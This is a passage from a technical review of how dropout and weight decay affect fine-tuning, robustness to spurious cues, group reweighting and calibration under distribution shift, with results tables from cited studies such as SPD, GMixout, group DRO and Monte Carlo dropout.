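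The extreme rate matters less than the title suggests. Zhang and Bottou's ResNet-50 results average 73.3% over the four datasets at the usual rate of 0.5, 74.0% at 0.9 and 73.5% at 0.95. Dropout on the last representation at the usual rate thus achieves nearly two-thirds of the gain. These are accuracies on new domains, so they don't show whether the improvement exceeds what better accuracy on familiar domains would predict.

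### Where bagging, dropout and L2 diverge

Zhang and Bottou argue that in a linear model, large dropout would have no special advantage. They compare it with an L2 penalty and with feature bagging, which trains many models on random subsets of the features and averages them. Suppose ten features each predict the answer perfectly, and some will be missing at test time. A model that relies on a single feature may lose all its predictive power if that feature is missing.

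All three methods avoid this by spreading the weight across features. In bagging, each model has to use whichever features it was given, while dropout and an L2 penalty both favour an even split among redundant inputs, such as the eight sensors. Zhang and Bottou call the three methods equivalent in this respect. This is only loosely true, because dropout's penalty also depends on the size of each feature, but the methods do push the weights in the same direction if the features have the same scale.

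In a deep network, they say, L2 regularisation of the inner layers encourages sparse representations instead. The two-layer example used earlier to explain low rank shows how this can happen. If a feature passes through two weights whose product is m, the smallest L2 penalty for that product is |m|. Using one feature with m = 1 gives a penalty of 1, and using ten features with m = 0.1 each gives 10 × 0.1, which is also 1. The penalty therefore no longer favours spreading weight across features, and if one feature is slightly stronger than the rest, the solution with the smallest penalty uses it alone.

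Dropout on the last representation still favours redundancy in such a network, because its penalty depends on the square of each feature's contribution, regardless of how the lower layers produce the feature.

### Why it fails from scratch

Large dropout doesn't help when the network starts from random weights. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, and found that the best dropout rate was about zero. Rates above 0.5 reduced accuracy on both familiar and new domains.

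Their explanation is that fine-tuning on a small dataset is nearly a linear process. Unlike training from scratch, which has to create features, it mostly selects and reweights features the network already has, and heavy dropout doesn't prevent that.

Dropout noise may explain why creating features is so much harder. At a dropout rate of p = 0.9, the standard deviation of a unit's contribution is √(0.9/0.1) = 3 times the contribution itself, so an output that depends on one unit is mostly noise. If the output depends equally on 900 units, their independent errors largely cancel, and the noise is a tenth of the signal. A good pretrained network may have hundreds of relevant features to average over, but a random network has very few.

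On this account, dropout should help more when pretraining has produced a richer set of features. Zhang and Bottou compared two ResNet-50s pretrained on the same images, one with basic augmentation and one with much heavier augmentation. Large dropout raised the average from 70.0% to 70.6% for the first and from 72.0% to 74.0% for the second. The trend is only suggestive, since the comparison involves just two pretrained networks. Heavier augmentation alone raised the average by 2.0 points, as much as dropout added to the better network.

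### Decay towards zero or towards the pretrained weights

During fine-tuning, weight decay can erase useful features that a network learned in pretraining. Zero is a safe value for weights that the training data don't determine if the network starts from random weights, but after pretraining those weights may encode something useful. Suppose a developer takes a network pretrained on many styles of image and fine-tunes it only on photographs. The weights that respond to pencil strokes get little gradient from photographs, so decay shrinks them and the network gradually loses its ability to recognize sketches.

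How much decay shrinks a weight depends on the learning rate, the decay coefficient and the number of steps. Over 10,000 steps with a coefficient of 0.1, a weight with no gradient shrinks by about 3% at a learning rate of 0.00003, but by 63% at 0.001. In a short run with a low learning rate, the shrinkage is slight and most of the damage comes from the gradient steps that fit the new data. Decay towards zero does not keep those changes small.

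The obvious alternative is to penalise the distance from the pretrained weights w₀:

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖²

This method is called L2-SP. A weight that the new data don't determine now stays at its pretrained value. With w₀ = 0, the formula is the ordinary L2 penalty.

Under LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning large models with limited compute, decay towards zero has nearly the same effect as decay towards the pretrained weights. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small addition to them that starts at zero. Ordinary weight decay shrinks this addition, which moves the network back towards its pretrained state.

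L2-SP has had mixed results. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned a CLIP model on clip art from DomainNet, a dataset of 345 categories in six styles. Without L2-SP, accuracy was 79.9% on clip art and 41.3% on four other styles. The best of eleven penalty strengths raised accuracy on the other styles only to 41.8%. A strong penalty, λ = 0.01, lowered accuracy to 69.7% on clip art and 37.2% on the other styles.

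L2-SP did much better when the task was to mark out the objects in an image and the shift was corruption. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on clear images and tested on images with fog, blur, noise or altered brightness. L2-SP raised the score for overlap between the predicted and true regions from 66.0 to 73.5 on clear images and from 44.0 to 56.7 on corrupted ones, narrowing the gap from 22 points to 17.

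### Holding back selected layers

Tian and colleagues think the weakness of L2-SP is that it pulls on every layer all the time. If the penalty is strong, the network can't fit the new data, and if it is weak, the network drifts. Their Selective Projection Decay (SPD) decides at each step which layers to pull back. For each layer, with g as the gradient of the loss, it computes

c = −g · (w − w₀)

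The vector w − w₀ is the layer's total movement so far, and −g is the direction in which the loss currently falls fastest. If c is positive, the two vectors point in roughly the same direction, and the layer moves freely. If c is negative, moving back towards the starting point would reduce the loss, and SPD restrains the layer.

For example, suppose a layer has two weights and has moved by (0.3, 0.1). With a gradient of (−1, 1), c is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so SPD lets the layer continue. With a gradient of (1, −1), c is −0.2, so SPD holds the layer back. Adam's steps include momentum from earlier gradients, so without this check they could carry the layer further in the same direction.

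The strength of SPD's pull depends on how much the latest step would increase the layer's distance from its pretrained weights. Suppose that distance was 0.40 and Adam's step would increase it to 0.50. At SPD's standard strength of 1, the layer returns to a distance of 0.40. At a strength of 2, it returns to 0.30. SPD applies no pull if the step doesn't increase the distance.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on all six. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy on the familiar style and the second is the average on the other five, in per cent:

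| Fine-tuned on | AdamW | L2-SP | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 84.8 / 39.3 | 82.3 / 37.3 | 87.1 / 45.9 |
| Clip art | 79.9 / 36.4 | 79.7 / 36.5 | 81.4 / 41.4 |
| Sketches | 72.3 / 34.3 | 71.1 / 35.8 | 74.0 / 39.4 |
| Quick doodles | 68.7 / 5.1 | 62.2 / 5.6 | 66.8 / 16.7 |

SPD improved accuracy much more on new styles than on familiar ones. After fine-tuning on doodles, it lost some accuracy on doodles but tripled it on the other styles. It also kept the network closer to its pretrained weights than L2-SP did, which suggests that it allows change in the layers that need it.

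On corrupted images in the object-marking task, SPD scored 60.1 and L2-SP scored 56.7. The gain was smaller when Tian and colleagues used LoRA to train PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures. SPD raised accuracy by 1.1 points on the familiar test set and by an average of 0.9 points on nine shifted ones, so there was no sign of extra robustness. For LLaMA-7B, a language model trained with LoRA, average accuracy on eight common-sense tests rose from 74.7% with AdamW to 77.8% with SPD, but the AdamW figure came from an earlier paper.

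WiSE-FT, a simpler method from Wortsman and colleagues, did better than SPD on natural shifts from ImageNet. It fine-tunes CLIP as usual and then averages the new weights with the original ones. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, average accuracy on four such shifts was 48.6% for CLIP without fine-tuning, 47.0% after plain fine-tuning, 50.1% with SPD and 55.6% with WiSE-FT. Combining SPD and WiSE-FT raised it to 56.5%. On ImageNet itself, WiSE-FT was about three points less accurate than SPD.

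Wortsman and colleagues also tried penalizing movement away from the original weights, but no penalty strength matched the best combinations of ImageNet and shifted accuracy that averaging achieved. For their larger CLIP model, an equal average of the original and fine-tuned weights had 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 76.9% under shift, both higher than the fine-tuned model's. However, this averaging method, WiSE-FT, needs a pretrained model that can already perform the task, as CLIP can.

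### Dropout that restores pretrained weights

Dropout, like weight decay, can be adapted to fine-tuning by replacing zero with the pretrained value. Mixout (2019) does this by resetting randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values at each training step. In a linear model with suitable rescaling, this gives dropout's usual penalty, applied to the change from the pretrained weights, w − w₀, instead of to w. It therefore acts as decay towards the pretrained weights, with a strength that depends on the data.

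Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, treat Mixout as an ensemble whose members share their weights, much as Srivastava and colleagues treated dropout. Averaging M similar models leaves an expected squared error of roughly

bias² + variance/M + covariance · (M − 1)/M

so it helps only if the members make different mistakes. With ten members and a variance of 1, the last two terms add up to 0.91 if the covariance is 0.9, but only 0.37 if it is 0.3. Mixout draws a new mask at every step, and Aminbeidokhti and colleagues found that the resulting members were nearly identical.

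Their version, GMixout, keeps each mask for many steps, typically 100 in their tests on DomainNet, so the members have time to diverge. It trains about a tenth of the weights at a time. After each round, it moves the reference weights halfway toward the newly trained ones, so the network isn't permanently tied to its pretrained state.

The table compares its scores with those of other ways of fine-tuning CLIP. The test data are new DomainNet styles, photographs from new camera traps (iWildCam), and four natural shifts from ImageNet. The iWildCam score balances missed animals against false identifications and averages over species. The others are accuracies in per cent.

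| Method | DomainNet | iWildCam | ImageNet shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 70.1 | 12.7 | 59.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.5 | 36.4 | 56.5 |
| SPD | 67.1 | 36.1 | not tested |
| Mixout | 67.3 | 32.9 | 54.4 |
| Training a fixed random tenth of the weights | 69.4 | 35.2 | 60.5 |
| GMixout | 72.6 | 38.4 | 60.7 |

On DomainNet, SPD recovered more than half of what plain fine-tuning had lost, but CLIP without fine-tuning still did better on the new styles. Staying close to the pretrained weights is most useful when the pretrained network already handles the new domain. CLIP hardly recognised the camera-trap animals, and on those images SPD gave no advantage and Mixout made results worse. GMixout addresses this case with a moving reference point.

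The moving reference works less well without the masks. When Aminbeidokhti and colleagues removed the masks but kept the moving reference, accuracy after fine-tuning on sketches fell from 75.3% to 68.3%. Limiting how many weights can change also explains much of the gain. Training only a fixed random tenth of the weights beat plain fine-tuning by almost eight points on DomainNet and came within 0.2 points of GMixout on the ImageNet shifts.

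Aminbeidokhti and colleagues warn, citing Zhang and Bottou, that ordinary dropout can disrupt what a pretrained network has learned. Yet when Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with dropout, it did better on new domains at every dropout rate they tried. Where dropout is applied may explain the difference. Applying dropout only to the last representation leaves the earlier layers' computations intact, whereas applying it throughout the network gives each layer inputs unlike those it received in pretraining.

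## Do they stop a network from relying on a spurious cue?

Neither dropout nor L2 weight decay stops a network from relying on a spurious cue by itself. An L2 penalty can even push a model towards the cue if it varies more than the right feature, because the model can then use it with smaller weights. With dropout, a network tends to keep using the cue alongside the right feature. A very strong L2 penalty helps when developers also label which training examples go against the cue and train on the group with the highest error.

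### Why a larger cue costs less

Suppose a linear model has to tell waterbirds (y = 1) from landbirds (y = −1) using two features. The shape feature always equals y. The background feature equals 5y in 90% of the training images and −5y in the other 10%. To output 1 or −1, the model needs a weight of 1 if it uses only shape, but only 0.2 if it uses only the background. L2 weight decay penalizes the squared weight, so the penalty for relying on the background is 25 times smaller (0.04 versus 1), even though the background gives the wrong answer for one training image in ten.

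The table shows what the model learns when it minimises half the mean squared error plus the L2 penalty. Each contribution is a feature's weight times its size. A negative number in the last column means that the model misclassifies the images with misleading backgrounds.

| Penalty λ | Contribution of shape | Contribution of background | Shape minus background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
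| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.56 | −0.28 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.49 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.15 |

Without a penalty, the model doesn't use the background because shape alone is enough to classify every image correctly. Once λ exceeds 0.47, the background outweighs the shape, and the model gets every exception wrong while still classifying 90% of the images correctly. A very strong penalty shrinks both contributions, but the background still determines the classification.

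In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) derive that the L2 penalty on any direction in the data is proportional to v²/a, where a is the direction's variance and v is its contribution to the typical output. The penalty therefore favours the directions in which the data vary most, whether or not they are relevant to the intended task.

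The problem in this example comes entirely from the difference in scale between the features. If the background took the values 1 and −1 instead of 5 and −5, shape would outweigh it at every penalty strength. Dropout on the inputs has the same effect without rescaling, because its penalty depends on each feature's contribution. With p = 0.5, shape contributes 0.40 and the background 0.24, so the model classifies the exceptions correctly.

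But dropout still gives the background a role it doesn't have in the unregularised model, since the background is useful whenever the mask removes the shape. At p = 0.9, the background contributes 77% as much as the shape. Very large dropout helped on new domains by keeping redundant features in use, and a spurious cue can be one of those features.

### A penalty tuned on clean data

In practice, developers choose the penalty that gives the best accuracy on clean data, where the cue still predicts the label. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove that a ridge regression model tuned this way still relies partly on the cue. They measure this reliance by replacing the object in an image with an unrelated one, keeping the background, and checking whether the model's output still varies with the original label. If a truck replaces a boat on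 the same blue water, any remaining tendency to answer "boat" comes from the water.

With more examples than inputs and no penalty, reliance on the spurious cue is zero on average. It rises at first with the penalty strength λ, and falls only when λ is large enough to shrink the whole output. The λ with the lowest error on clean data lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising. The proof assumes noisy training answers, many more examples than inputs, and core features (those that determine the answer) that vary equally and independently. The penalty reduces the error from fitting noise, but it also shrinks the weights on the core features. Relying on the cue makes up for part of that loss as long as the cue still predicts the answer.

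Removing weight decay doesn't stop a large network from relying on a spurious cue. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, and it relied on the cue even with almost no weight decay. They explain this with a simpler network whose first layer has fixed random weights. When this network has many more units than there are training examples, its predictions nearly match those of ridge regression with a positive penalty, even if it was trained without one. In one of their simulations, this implicit penalty was about 0.05.

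An L2 penalty does help in some cases. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, simulated data from three training environments and tested on a fourth. Some features depended only on the environment and had no effect on the answer. Without a penalty, the model fitted its training data almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.0009, but its error was 29.3 on unseen data from the training environments and 63.9 in the new one. An L2 penalty cut these errors to 3.6 and 13.6, so much of the gain came from less overfitting. The penalty can remove weights that fit a cue by chance, but in the bird example the cue does predict the answer in the training distribution.

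*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports another result favourable to weight decay. It concerns methods in which people mark the parts of an input that the network should ignore. For several of these methods, avoiding the cue depended more on the strength of weight decay than on the number of marked examples. Here too, the training data contained direct information about the cue.

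### Removing the advantage of scale

Whitening transforms the features so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. In the bird example, an L2 penalty on whitened features shrinks the whole output but leaves the background's weight at zero for any λ. Whitening doesn't require knowing what the cue is.

Holstege and colleagues whitened features from trained networks, then fit a linear classifier to them with an L2 penalty. On Waterbirds, they measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Whitening raised it by 13.5 percentage points. Scaling each feature to a variance of 1 instead left it 23.6 points lower than whitening did. Scaling leaves the correlations in place, so many correlated features can still add up to a direction with high variance.

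Whitening also helped on CelebA, where a model classifies celebrities' hair in photographs as blond or dark and gender is the spurious cue. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The cue there is negation words such as "never", which often occur in contradictions. Whitening removes the preference for high-variance features, so it helps only if the cue is one of them. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be, and that a model may need it to judge some sentences correctly.

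### Strong L2 and the worst-off group

A large network can classify every training example correctly and still make errors on new images because it relies on a spurious cue. It can use the background to classify most training images and memorise the exceptions. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training reached 100% accuracy on every group of training images but only 60.0% on the worst group of test images.

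They tried to fix this with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, while group DRO minimises the average loss of the group where it is highest. It keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes examples from one group, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to 1, and takes a gradient step in proportion to the group's weight. Developers have to label the group of each training example, but not of each test example.

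Sagawa and colleagues ran both methods with the default L2 penalty and with a very strong one, using coefficients of 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. These are the test accuracies, in per cent:

| Dataset and penalty | Ordinary, average | Ordinary, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, default | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
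| CelebA, default | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |

With the default penalty, group DRO gained 17 points on the worst group of Waterbirds but nothing on CelebA. Once a network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost no training loss left to reduce.

A strong penalty keeps the network from memorising every training image, so it misclassifies some of them. Ordinary training tends to make these mistakes where they add least to the average training error. Waterbirds on land are so rare in the training images that misclassifying them all adds only 1.2 points to that average. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group fell to 35.7% even on the training images. Group DRO kept it at 97.5%, and most of that accuracy carried over to the test images because the penalty had also narrowed the gap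 between training and test accuracy.

Compared with ordinary training at the default penalty, the combination lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on CelebA, but raised worst-group accuracy by 25 and 46 points. Tuning on average accuracy can hide losses on the worst group. In ordinary training on CelebA, the strong penalty raised average accuracy by a point but lowered worst-group accuracy by more than three.

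Stopping training early can have the same effect as the L2 penalty, because it also prevents a perfect fit. With early stopping, group DRO reached 86.0% and 88.3% accuracy on the worst groups of Waterbirds and CelebA, compared with 6.7% and 25.0% for ordinary training. For BERT on MultiNLI, a stronger L2 penalty gave similar or worse results, but early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%. BERT's default dropout was not enough to make group DRO work, since the network still fitted 99% of the worst group's training examples.

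Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a tuned constant. This gives small groups more weight during training. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

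### Reweighting fades as training continues

A simpler remedy is to multiply the loss of each example from a rare group by a large number. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether such weights change what a network learns. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other, and counted how many test images it labelled as dogs.

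Early in training, the importance weights had a large effect. After 1,000 passes through the data, networks trained with very different importance weights labelled about the same share of images as dogs and mostly agreed on individual images. An L2 penalty of 0.001 restored part of the weights' effect, while dropout with p = 0.5 did not. Byrd and Lipton tested only one strength of each, but they had predicted the difference from theory.

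The theory starts from separable data, which a model can classify without any errors. Take a linear classifier whose weight vector has length R, and let m be an example's distance from the boundary on the correct side. When the model is confident, the usual classification loss on that example is about e^(−Rm). Multiplying the loss by k gives

k · e^(−Rm) = e^(−R(m − ln k / R))

Giving an example k times the weight therefore has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by ln k / R. For k = 256, the shift is 0.55 when R = 10 but only 0.0055 when R = 1,000. On separable data, increasing the weight norm R always lowers the loss, so R keeps growing and the effect of k disappears. The boundary ends up where the margin between the classes is widest, which depends only on where the examples are.

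An L2 penalty stops R from growing, so some of the shift remains. Dropout doesn't stop R from growing, because larger weights keep lowering the loss as long as the network still classifies the training examples correctly when units are dropped, and dropout's penalty shrinks as the model becomes confident.

The formula also shows why the weights take so long to lose their effect. The gradients shrink as the fit improves, so in the linear case R grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Doubling R, which halves the shift, requires roughly squaring the number of steps. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted networks took more than 100 passes to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Many published successes with reweighting may depend on ending training well before the weights lose their effect.

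When an L2 penalty preserves the effect of reweighting, the same weight k produces a different shift at each penalty strength, because the shift is ln k / R and the penalty sets R. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the penalty on this basis but offer no rule. Removing examples of the common class, by contrast, did change the networks' answers, because it changes which points the boundary has to separate.

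### Later work on reweighting

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a formal account of the fading effect, based on gradient descent's tendency to find wide margins. Sagawa and colleagues' results also fit it. When they tuned both the L2 penalty and the stopping time for the worst group, sampling every group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, close to group DRO's 91.4% and 88.9%. Ordinary training with the same tuning reached only 63.7% and 47.8%. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training.

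More recent work avoids separable data altogether. Developers now often keep a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer on a small new dataset. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights do have a lasting effect there, because the last layer usually has too few parameters to separate the examples. But the usual choice of weight is too small. If a fraction π of the examples belongs to the rare class, the standard weight is r = (1 − π)/π. Let δ be the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. For squared error and bell-shaped classes, the weight that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

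r + (r − 1) · δ / (2π − δ)

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the standard weight is 4 and the correct weight is 7. If δ exceeds 2π, no weight makes the errors equal. Stromberg and colleagues found the same trend on CelebA, where smaller retraining sets needed larger weights.

They also compared weighting with removing examples of the common class, which Byrd and Lipton had suggested as an alternative. Both methods balanced the errors between the two classes, but removal produced a higher error in each because it left fewer examples to learn from. So Byrd and Lipton's result holds for networks that fit their training data perfectly, but not for every use of reweighting.

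### When several rules fit the training data

A spurious cue is one case of a more general problem, in which two rules give the same answers on all the training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied this problem by training 270 small transformers to accept some strings of brackets and reject others. Every accepted training string was properly nested, like "(())", and every rejected one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting.

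Strings such as "())(" have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are nested incorrectly, so a network's answers to them show which rule it has learned. None appeared in training. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the weight decay, the order of the data and the starting weights, and used no dropout. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

The clearest results came from one-layer networks. All 60 that had weight decay learned to count. Of the 30 without it, 18 accepted any revealing string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used that rule on ordinary strings, since it would have wrongly accepted half of the strings that should be rejected. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from early in training and that weight decay removes such leftovers, which would fit its tendency to eliminate weak connections and lower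 a layer's rank.

Weight decay made these networks more consistent, but whether that is an improvement depends on the developer's goal. Counting is correct if the task is to compare quantities. If the task is to find errors in computer code, the network should reject "())(", but a network that counts accepts every string of this kind. The first-symbol rule rejects about 55% of them, though for a bad reason. When rejection is treated as the correct answer, one-layer networks without weight decay averaged about 33% on the revealing strings, and those with weight decay scored zero.

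The direction of the effect also changed with depth, with weight decay making nesting more likely in two-layer networks and counting more likely in three-layer networks. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the architecture and settings. Even with the same settings, changing only the data order or the starting weights could change accuracy on the revealing strings by more than 90 points.

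### Modular addition without weight decay

Weight decay isn't always necessary for learning a general rule. In modular addition, a network is given two numbers and has to output the remainder after dividing their sum by a fixed number. Networks often memorise the training pairs first and only much later start to answer new pairs correctly, which is known as grokking. A common explanation is that weight decay slowly replaces the memorised answers with a rule that needs smaller weights.

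In *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a two-layer network on addition without weight decay, using 80% of all pairs, and it still reached perfect accuracy on the rest. They attribute this to the symmetries of addition, such as x + y = y + x. Adding a loss term that penalises violations of these symmetries made the network reach perfect accuracy up to 100 times sooner. They argue that weight decay helps mainly by simplifying the network's internal representation after it has learned the rule.

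The task was fairly easy because the training set contained 80% of the pairs. About four out of five held-out pairs also appeared there in reverse order, so a network that had learned only that order doesn't matter could answer most of the test. Weight decay wasn't required under these conditions, but it may still matter when the network sees far fewer pairs. The test pairs also came from the same task as the training pairs, so the experiment can't show which rule a network would follow where two rules disagree.

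The symmetry term works because Hwang and Park knew which rule they wanted and put part of it into the loss. Group labels do the same for Waterbirds by marking the images in which the background is misleading. An L2 penalty or a dropout rate affects which of the rules that fit the training data a network learns, but it contains no information about which one the developer intended. Suppose one developer wants a network that counts brackets and another wants one that checks nesting. If they use the same training strings, settings and random seed, they get the same network, and it is wrong for one of them.

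## Do they keep a network's confidence trustworthy under shift?

Neither dropout nor weight decay reliably keeps confidence in line with accuracy when the data shift. Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on at test time, usually makes networks less overconfident on corrupted images, but an ensemble of separately trained networks usually does better. Dropout used only in training can make a network both more accurate and more overconfident on shifted images. Weight decay tends to lower confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It has prevented severe overconfidence in fine-tuned language models, but only at 10,000 or more times the default strength.

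### Leaving the masks on

Standard dropout switches the masks off at test time and makes one prediction per input. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving them on. The network processes the same input T times with fresh masks. The average of the predictions is the answer, and their spread measures uncertainty. This works with any network trained with dropout, because training doesn't change.

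Averaging over Monte Carlo dropout passes lowers a classifier's confidence, and lowers it most when an answer depends on only a few units. Suppose a network chooses between two classes and gives one of them a score of 4, which means 98% confidence. If the whole score comes from one unit and p = 0.5, half of the passes give a score of 8, or almost 100% confidence, and the other half give a score of 0, or 50% confidence. The average is 75%. If 100 units contribute equally, most passes score between 3.2 and 4.8, and the average confidence stays near 98%.

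Gal and Ghahramani justify the method as an approximation to Bayesian averaging. Each mask amounts to a random draw of the weights, in which a unit's outgoing weights are either all at their learned values or all zero. They show that training with dropout and an L2 penalty brings this distribution as close as its simple form allows to the exact Bayesian one for a deep Gaussian process, a layered statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. For a network that predicts a number ŷ, the variance is

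1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ)²

The last two terms together give the spread between passes. The first term is the assumed noise in the answers, which grows with the L2 coefficient, so the penalty also affects the uncertainty estimate.

One of their tests used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training period, standard dropout predicted an implausible value with no indication of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout was just as wrong, but its predictions varied enough between passes to show that they were unreliable.

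### A spread that ignores the amount of data

An important objection is that the dropout rate largely sets the spread between passes in advance. In a linear model with one input x, learned weight w and dropout rate p, the standard deviation between passes is |wx|√(p/(1 − p)). At p = 0.5 and x = 1, that equals the size of the learned weight, whether the model has seen a hundred examples or a million. Exact Bayesian uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. If the inputs and the errors in the training answers both have variance 1, its standard deviation at x = 1 is about 0.1 after 100 examples and 0.001 after a million.

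Lowering the dropout rate p as the dataset grows only partly solves this. Blanchet and colleagues' rule makes p proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Under this rule, going from 100 examples to a million shrinks the spread by a factor of about 10, while the Bayesian uncertainty shrinks by a factor of 100.

The spread can also be too small. If a pixel was always black in training and an L2 penalty has shrunk its weight w to zero, the pixel adds nothing to the spread. The passes then differ no more when the pixel is bright, although the training data contain no information about such images. Exact Bayesian averaging does reflect this uncertainty, but with the loss of accuracy that Izmailov and colleagues found.

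### Calibration as corruption grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the standard test of these methods under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 types of corruption at five severities. The methods included Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks trained from different starting weights, and temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by a constant chosen to give the best-calibrated confidence on held-out clean data.

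The table gives the ECE, as a percentage, across the 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, last layer only | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
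| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Ovadia and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout was as well calibrated as an ensemble of networks on the median corruption, but clearly worse on the harder ones. Calibration worsened with severity for every method. The ensemble's advantage doesn't seem to come from having more parameters, because doubling the number of filters in the single networks didn't help under medium or strong corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

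Better calibration didn't always mean better predictions. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better, and both errors and misplaced confidence raise it. On corrupted ImageNet images, the median score was 0.754 for Monte Carlo dropout, 0.733 for the ordinary network and 0.667 for the ensemble. Ovadia and colleagues tuned the dropout rate on their other datasets but not on ImageNet, which may explain dropout's poor result.

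Dropout did best on a dataset of advertisements, where the task was to predict clicks and the shift replaced categories at random. Its median ECE was 8.5%, compared with 10.0% for the ensemble and 9.7% for the ordinary network. Dropout also had a better Brier score than the ensemble when the shift replaced more than 60% of the categories. Temperature scaling worsened the ordinary network's Brier score.

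### Newer comparisons with ensembles

Recent work on images supports the same ranking. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, followed Ovadia and colleagues' protocol with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These are their results in per cent, averaged over five runs, with corruption at the highest severity:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
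|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 | 3.4 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6 | 2.1 | 57.8 | 25.1 |
| Ensemble | 95.2 | 0.7 | 57.5 | 20.6 |

Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble were about equally accurate on corrupted images, so the ensemble's lower ECE reflects more appropriate confidence. Even so, confidence with an ECE of 20.6% is far from trustworthy.

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference to dropout masks producing variations on one trained solution, whereas separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions. On the corrupted images, the ensemble's members disagreed about twice as much as the dropout passes did. Monte Carlo dropout was also no better than a single network at identifying photographs of house numbers as outside the CIFAR-10 categories, while the ensemble was better than both.

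An ensemble can lose this advantage if its members learn nearly the same function. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) measured the rank correlation between each method's uncertainty and its actual errors. Under strong shift, the correlation was 0.83 for an ensemble of five and 0.45 for Monte Carlo dropout. Under mild shift, it was 0.42 for dropout but 0.04 for the ensemble, whose members had converged to almost the same solution.

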